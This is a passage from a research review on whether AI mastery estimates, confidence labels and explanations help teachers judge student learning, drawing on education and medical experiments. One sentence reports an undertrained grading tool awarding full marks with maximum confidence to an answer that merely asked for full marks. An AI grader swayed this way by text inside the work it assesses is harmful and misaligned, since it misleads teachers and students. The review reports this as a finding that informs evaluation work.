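The label and the extra time together helped people resist wrong advice, but when the advice was wrong, these people were still 18 percentage points less accurate than people who had not seen it. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group and close to the AI's 60%.

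Extra time alone made almost no difference in this experiment. The label may account for most of the effect, but no group had the label without the extra time, so Rastogi and colleagues can't tell. They also found that people who got more time without a label agreed less often with the AI when it was confident, perhaps because they noticed long waits only on its weakest predictions and so underestimated it. A mastery tool that slows teachers down at certain points should probably show them the reason.

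### Showing how sure the model is

A mastery estimate from Bayesian knowledge tracing, such as 0.79, depends on the model's settings, which may not suit a particular class. The estimate doesn't include that uncertainty, though it may seem to because it is already a probability. In the earlier example, the calculation used a starting share of 40% for students who had mastered factoring before the first question. The table shows how the estimate would change if the true share were 20%.

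| Record so far | Estimate if 40% started with mastery | Estimate if 20% did |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Two right answers | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Three right answers | 0.99 | 0.98 |

A dashboard could display the range from 0.60 to 0.79 after one answer. The teacher would see that the estimate depends heavily on an assumption about the class, and that two more right answers would remove most of the doubt. The range would also show that two right answers might not be enough to reach a cut-off of 0.95. It would not reveal problems outside the settings the designer chose to vary, such as copied homework.

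We don't know whether teachers would judge better with such a range. *Evaluating the effect of uncertainty visualisation in open learner models* studied a related display, but with students. The display showed them where the system's estimate of their knowledge conflicted with their own confidence in their answers.

The closest recent evidence comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which compared explanations with probabilities in two experiments, one with visual puzzles and one with logic questions from the American law school admission test. Each group had 20 people, who each answered ten questions. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six. The table shows overall accuracy and, in brackets, how often people found the right answer when the AI was wrong.

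| What people saw | Visual puzzles | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer and its probability for every option | 60.5% (37.5%) | 47.0% (35.0%) |
| AI's answer and an AI-written explanation | lower (16.2%) | 72.5% (47.5%) |
| AI's answer only | lower | 48.5% (27.5%) |

People without AI scored only 24.6% on the puzzles, and people with any kind of AI support scored much higher. The differences between the kinds of support were not significant. People who saw probabilities recovered from the AI's errors more often than people who read explanations, but the probabilities and explanations came from different AI models, which made different mistakes, and some mistakes may have been easier to spot.

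Explanations were clearly the best form of support on the logic questions, and the only one that made people more accurate than the AI alone, which scored 60%. Probabilities did not help at all on these questions.

A likely reason is that people can check a logical argument against the text of the question, while a verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to verify. If so, explanations of mastery estimates should refer to things the teacher can check. A teacher can easily compare "The student factored the expression correctly but lost the signs in the last step" with the student's work, but not "Low engagement reduced the estimate." This is an inference from a different task, and the tutor study by Chen and colleagues is a reason not to rely on it too much. In that study, written reasons about a short piece of praise led people to accept more wrong verdicts, even though they could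 easily reread the praise.

An earlier experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows why a popular explanation may not be useful. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 49% when they also saw an explanation. Their confidence, however, rose only at this last stage.

### Withholding weak estimates

A tool could also show no estimate when the model is unsure. This might help in cases like those in the radiology experiment, where advice did the most harm when the AI was uncertain. Some grading tools already leave uncertain cases to a person, although they judge single answers rather than mastery.

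*CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that grades short answers automatically when its confidence is high and sends the rest to a person. On three datasets, it graded 35 to 65% of the answers itself, and those grades agreed closely with expert grades. Agreement was much lower on the answers it sent to a person, so its confidence helped separate reliable grades from unreliable ones. *Pensieve Grader* (2025) describes a product for grading handwritten work that labels each grade as high, medium or low confidence. Instructors can hide the AI's grade or set the product to require their confirmation.

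Having teachers check only the uncertain results works only to the extent that the system's confidence matches its accuracy. *CHiLLER* (2026), a paper on a similar grading tool, reports that this match depended strongly on the course. In one test, a version with too little training on the course gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that only asked for full marks. A teacher who checks only the uncertain results would miss that answer, as well as the student who copies every answer.

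These papers measure the accuracy of the grades a tool keeps when it withholds its weak estimates, but none shows that withholding them improves teachers' judgments. A fair test would also measure how teachers handle the withheld cases, which are harder than average, and whether they stop checking the grades the tool keeps.

Two large trials with teachers could settle some of these questions, at least for grading. In one, registered in 2025, Goulas and colleagues plan to compare AI grading suggestions with and without a short explanation. The 500 teachers who see the explanation would also see context about the task, so the trial can't show which of the two matters. The other, *Teacher Biases and AI*, plans to recruit 3,000 teachers. It would compare two versions of a trained AI assistant, one designed to give fair guidance and one to be systematically harsh, so it could show how far teachers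 follow biased guidance. Neither registration lists results yet, although both trials planned to finish collecting data by July 2026.

### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, including when schools use the results to steer students' learning. This probably covers many tools that estimate mastery. Article 14 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the result. The article doesn't prescribe a particular display, such as a confidence label or an explanation, or require evidence that teachers judge more accurately with the system than without it. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments now in force have postponed these duties from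 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

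## Do gains last without the tool, and do they reach students?

No study has shown that seeing mastery estimates makes teachers better judges once the estimates are gone, or that students learn more because their teachers' judgments improved. Existing studies test only parts of this process. AI feedback taught trainee teachers to justify their diagnoses better, but it did not clearly make the diagnoses more accurate. Medical students who had worked with an AI later read scans more accurately on their own. In one classroom experiment, students learned more when their teachers saw live information about them, but nobody measured whether the teachers judged mastery better.

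### Better information or a better judge?

Teacher A, from the earlier example, rates every student 0.10 too high. Suppose A sees estimates that are exactly right and moves halfway toward each one, so the error falls to 0.05. Three cases would look the same while A is using the tool but lead to different errors once it is gone. If A has only been reading numbers off the screen, the error will return to 0.10. If A has noticed that the estimates are always lower and has learned to subtract 0.10, the error will disappear, even for new students. If A has stopped reading students' working, the error may end up larger than 0.10.

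To find out whether gains last without the tool, researchers have to take it away and ask the teacher to judge new students. They also need a comparison group that practises without the AI, because practice alone can improve judgment. The XIA experiment did not include such a test, since its single session almost certainly ended with the tool still open.

### AI feedback on trainee teachers' reasoning

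Sailer, Bauer and colleagues (2023) did take the AI away in *Adaptive feedback from artificial neural networks facilitates pre-service teachers’ diagnostic reasoning*. Their 178 participants, pre-service teachers in Germany, diagnosed learning difficulties rather than mastery of a skill. The six fictional pupils had problems such as dyslexia or attention deficit disorder. For each pupil, the trainees could read schoolwork, a description of behaviour and a conversation with the parents before writing their diagnosis and reasons.

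After each case, half the trainees received an expert's solution to compare with their own, and the other half received AI feedback on what they had written. A neural network trained on explanations from 118 earlier trainees detected which symptoms and reasoning steps the text contained. It then selected feedback from about 40 paragraphs that experts had written for that case, such as one pointing out a symptom the trainee had missed. Some trainees worked alone and others in pairs.

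At the end, each trainee diagnosed two new pupils alone and without feedback. Accuracy was the share of cases in which the trainee named the correct diagnosis, and justification was the share of six key pieces of evidence the trainee mentioned. The figures in the table are adjusted for prior knowledge and time spent on the material.

| How trainees had practised | Correct diagnosis | Key evidence mentioned |
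|---|---|---|
| Alone, expert solution | 74% | 33% |
| Alone, AI feedback | 80% | 43% |
| In pairs, expert solution | 32% | 35% |
| In pairs, AI feedback | 71% | 45% |

AI feedback clearly improved the justifications. Trainees mentioned about 2.6 of the six pieces of evidence instead of 2.0, a gain of 10 percentage points. Among trainees who had worked alone, the difference in accuracy was not significant. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −11 to +23 points, so a useful gain remains possible.

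The pairs with the expert solution did far worse than everyone else at naming the diagnosis. Sailer and colleagues suspect that coordinating with a partner while comparing two long solutions overloaded them. They also point out that the instructions asked trainees to justify their diagnosis but did not stress that they had to state it. Some trainees may therefore have lost the point by leaving the diagnosis out rather than getting it wrong.

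In its account of the trial, the University of Cambridge argues that justification is the skill most teachers need, because specialists make the formal diagnosis and teachers supply the evidence. That is reasonable for dyslexia. But no specialist follows the teacher in assessing whether a student has mastered factoring, and the teacher's own judgment determines what the student does next.

A larger study supports both results. In *AI‐based adaptive feedback in simulations for teacher education*, Bauer, Sailer and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in regular online courses with 332 pre-service teachers at five German universities, and added a group that did no simulation. AI feedback again led to better justifications than the expert solution did, and also to better ones than no simulation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups, including the one that had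 not practised on the cases.

Neither result provides much evidence about how long the benefit lasts. The first experiment took just under three hours on average, including the final test, so the better justifications only had to last until the end of the session.

### Why feedback afterwards differs from an estimate beforehand

The trainees had to diagnose a pupil before they saw the AI's feedback and could not change their answer afterwards, so the feedback could help only with the next pupil. A teacher who sees "Factoring quadratics: 0.80" before judging may never find out what they would have got wrong without it.

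The German feedback also differs from a mastery estimate in content. Similar feedback might tell the algebra teacher, "You did not mention that the student factored correctly and then lost the signs," and the teacher can then look for the same error in another student's work. A mastery estimate of 0.80 applies only to one student on one day.

A mastery tool can't simply copy this method by hiding its estimate until the teacher has judged. In the German experiments, experts had settled the correct diagnosis in advance, and the AI only had to analyze the trainees' explanations. There is no such established answer for the algebra student's mastery, so a tool that corrected teachers against its own estimate would train them to agree with it, even when it was wrong. The student's later answers would make better feedback because they don't depend on the model's estimate. For example, a teacher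 who judged Bea's mastery at 0.80 might then see her solve two of six new problems.

### Medical students who trained or practised with AI

People can also learn from an AI's estimates, at least when they are beginners and the AI is more accurate than they are. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital. Medical students with no radiology experience judged from CT scans whether a lung growth was cancer. The correct answers came from tissue samples after surgery or, for harmless growths, from three years of follow-up. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 test scans.

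In the first experiment, 336 students attended a 25-minute workshop on ten cases and then diagnosed the 30 scans. The researchers randomly assigned students to see the AI's output in the workshop, during the diagnoses, in both or in neither. The output included the outline of the growth, its measurements and the probability of cancer. In the second experiment, with 240 students, one group had the AI for only the first 15 scans. Another group saw only the outlines and probabilities, and only in the workshop. The results for this experiment cover the last 15 scans, when nobody had AI.

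| Experiment | When students saw AI output | AI available when scored? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Never | No | 68% |
| First | Workshop only | No | 71% |
| First | Diagnoses only | Yes | 75% |
| First | Both | Yes | 81% |
| Second | Never | No | 78% |
| Second | Workshop only, reduced output | No | 82% |
| Second | First 15 scans only | No | 88% |

The last row is the best evidence that skill can last after the tool is removed. Students who had practised with the AI were 10 percentage points more accurate when working without it than students who had never had it (confidence interval 6 to 14 points). Seeing the AI only in the workshop brought gains of 3 and 4 points.

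Overall accuracy can improve while the mix of errors changes. In the first experiment, students who had seen the AI only in the workshop later raised fewer false alarms, but the share of cancers they found fell by about 5 percentage points, a drop just short of statistical significance. In the second experiment, students in both AI groups found more cancers than the control group, so it isn't clear that training with AI makes people miss them. Studies of mastery judgments could check for a similar change by counting students wrongly held back separately from those wrongly moved on.

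The workshop also helped students use the AI better. When the AI was right, students who had seen it in the workshop went against it 16% of the time, compared with 23% for those who had not. When it was wrong, the two groups went against it about equally often (65% and 67%). These beginners rejected wrong advice much more often than the tutors who saw GPT-4's verdicts when judging praise.

### Do people who learn from the same AI make the same mistakes?

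If every teacher in a department learns from one model, a colleague's second opinion may be worth less. He and colleagues tested this by forming imaginary panels of three students and taking the majority diagnosis. If each member is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the panel is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

In the first experiment, p was 0.68 for students who had never seen the AI, which predicts 0.76 for a panel. Their panels reached only 0.70, because members tended to be wrong about the same scans. Seeing the AI only in the workshop widened this shortfall slightly, from 6 to 7 points in the first experiment and from 5 to 6 in the second. Making diagnoses with the AI narrowed it to 2 points while students still had the AI and to 3 points after they lost it.

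The researchers suggest that people who work through cases with an AI develop their own rules for reading scans, so their remaining errors differ from person to person. A simpler explanation is that the formula treats all scans as equally hard. A few very hard scans then produce a shortfall even if the students share no bad habits, and an AI that helps people with those scans will reduce the shortfall.

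These findings all come from beginners who learned from an accurate AI within a short experiment. Experienced teachers have less to learn from such a tool and more existing skill that it could weaken. If a mastery model's skill labels were wrong, teachers would learn its mistakes.

### Can regular use make teachers worse?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether teachers lose diagnostic skill by using AI regularly. The most discussed evidence from another profession concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that may become cancer. In a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), experienced doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterward.

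That is a drop of about a fifth, but the AI may not have caused it. The study compared patients from before and after the change, and the two groups differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. It covered only 19 doctors and did not report how long they spent looking. Neither the number of growths found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had lost skill.

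The colonoscopy study is consistent with the lung-scan experiments, because the medical students in the experiments had almost no skill to lose and used the AI for one set of cases, whereas the colonoscopy doctors were experienced and used it routinely. The worry is that teachers might stop practising. Recognising a lost minus sign takes practice at reading students' working, and a teacher who relies on the estimate for a year will have read less of it.

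### Do students learn more when teachers judge accurately?

Even a lasting improvement in judgment helps students only if the teacher acts on it and the action works. The first of these steps can fail. In Khalid and colleagues' experiment with simulated students, teachers who could see ability estimates did not choose better tasks. Studies of the whole process with real students have had mixed results.

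*Does teacher judgment accuracy matter?* (Kolovou, Hochweber and Praetorius, 2024) followed 646 students of 35 language teachers for three years. The researchers measured the accuracy of teachers' judgments both for the class or teacher as a whole and for each student. The student-level measure predicted achievement in German, and they conclude that such measures deserve more attention.

Teacher B from the earlier example judged four students almost exactly but badly underestimated Emma. A class-level measure of accuracy, such as the correlation between B's judgments and true mastery, has the same value for all five students. If accuracy helps because students get work that suits them, only Emma should suffer, and it takes a student-level measure to detect that. A student-level measure also gives researchers hundreds of values to analyse, whereas this study had only 42 classes.

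Kolovou and colleagues expected teachers who judged their students accurately to teach better, and their students to learn more as a result. They found no sign that teaching quality explained the link between accuracy and learning. Accuracy may have helped students in some other way, or it may not have been the cause. For example, a student who works steadily is probably both easier to judge and likely to make progress.

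A larger study found no benefit from accuracy. *Should teachers be accurate or (overly) positive?* (Förster, Humberg and colleagues, 2021) compared 145 teachers' judgments with the reading progress of 2,880 students across eight tests. Students' earlier achievement was the best predictor of progress. In reading comprehension, students also learned more when their teacher had judged them more highly, whether or not the judgment was accurate.

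If high judgments themselves help students, a tool that corrects a teacher's generous estimate could do some harm. However, the study did not assign judgments at random. A teacher may rate a student above the test score because the student is better than one test showed, and that student would probably progress anyway.

### Live information in the teacher's glasses

The most direct evidence about students comes from a classroom experiment that Holstein, McLaren and Aleven first reported in 2018. *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021) gives a fuller account. Teachers wore smart glasses called Lumilo while their students practised linear equations with tutoring software. The glasses displayed an icon above each student's head, such as a red question mark for a student who was unlikely to master a skill without help. Teachers could also open a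 screen showing the skills a student was struggling with and examples of recent errors.

The experiment included 18 middle-school classes with eight experienced mathematics teachers in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher's classes to three conditions:

- the teacher had no glasses
- the teacher had simplified glasses that could show any student's screen from a distance, but no analysis
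- the teacher had the full version

Students took a 15-minute test, worked with the software for two lessons and took another test. Of the 343 students, 57 were excluded because they missed at least one day, leaving 286. Students learned most when their teacher had the full version of the glasses, less when the teacher had a simplified version without the analysis, and least when the teacher had no glasses.

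Teachers with the full version spent much more of their time with students who had scored low on the first test. Those students gained more than similar students in the other two conditions, while high scorers did about equally well in all three. This narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger students.

### Why these gains don't show better mastery judgments

The researchers did not ask the teachers to estimate anyone's mastery, so the study has no judgments to score. Teachers could have produced the same result by walking to the nearest red question mark, without judging what the student knew.

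The help was often not about mathematics. In earlier pilot lessons with Lumilo, visits lasted about 24 seconds on average, and teachers often just encouraged the student or asked what the next step should be. Many icons also showed behaviour rather than knowledge. In one case, an icon prompted a good judgment that was unrelated to mastery of equations. It suggested that a seventh-grader was off task, which the teacher thought was out of character, so the teacher asked how the student was feeling and learned about a recent break-up.

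Tes, a British magazine for teachers, quotes the 2018 paper as suggesting that the simplified glasses worked partly because students knew their teacher was monitoring them. This awareness probably does not explain the added benefit of the analysis, because comparing the two kinds of glasses controls for much of its effect.

One finding does suggest that diagnosing students' errors may contribute to their learning. *Teacher noticing and student learning in human-AI partnered classrooms* examined how learning in ten classrooms where teachers used such glasses was associated with teachers looking at students, visiting them and opening their detailed screens. Opening the screens had the strongest association, after adjusting for students' earlier knowledge and their work in the software. Teachers may have understood those students' errors better, but they also chose whose screens to open, so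 the association can't establish that.

### What later studies add

Few trials have tested dashboards for teachers. *Have Learning Analytics Dashboards Lived Up to the Hype?* (2023) reviewed 38 studies of how dashboards affected students. Only students saw the dashboard in 30 of the studies, and nine of the 38 were randomised trials. No published trial appears to have repeated the Lumilo experiment on a larger scale, although IES, the US Department of Education's research agency, has funded a successor called Lumilo 2.

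*Sticky Help, Bounded Effects* (Jin, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) raises doubts about how long the benefits of a teacher's help last. The study analysed 1.4 million actions by 339 students in 14 classes that used MATHia, a mathematics tutor, and teachers' records of whom they had helped. Students learned more in the lessons where they received help, but the help did not predict how well they acquired skills in later lessons. Teachers also tended to return to students they had already helped, even after the researchers accounted for who was currently idle or struggling.

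This study was not an experiment. Teachers presumably helped students who were having more trouble than the software recorded, which would make the help look less effective than it was. Still, the Lumilo experiment measured learning over only two lessons, so its gains could have faded too.
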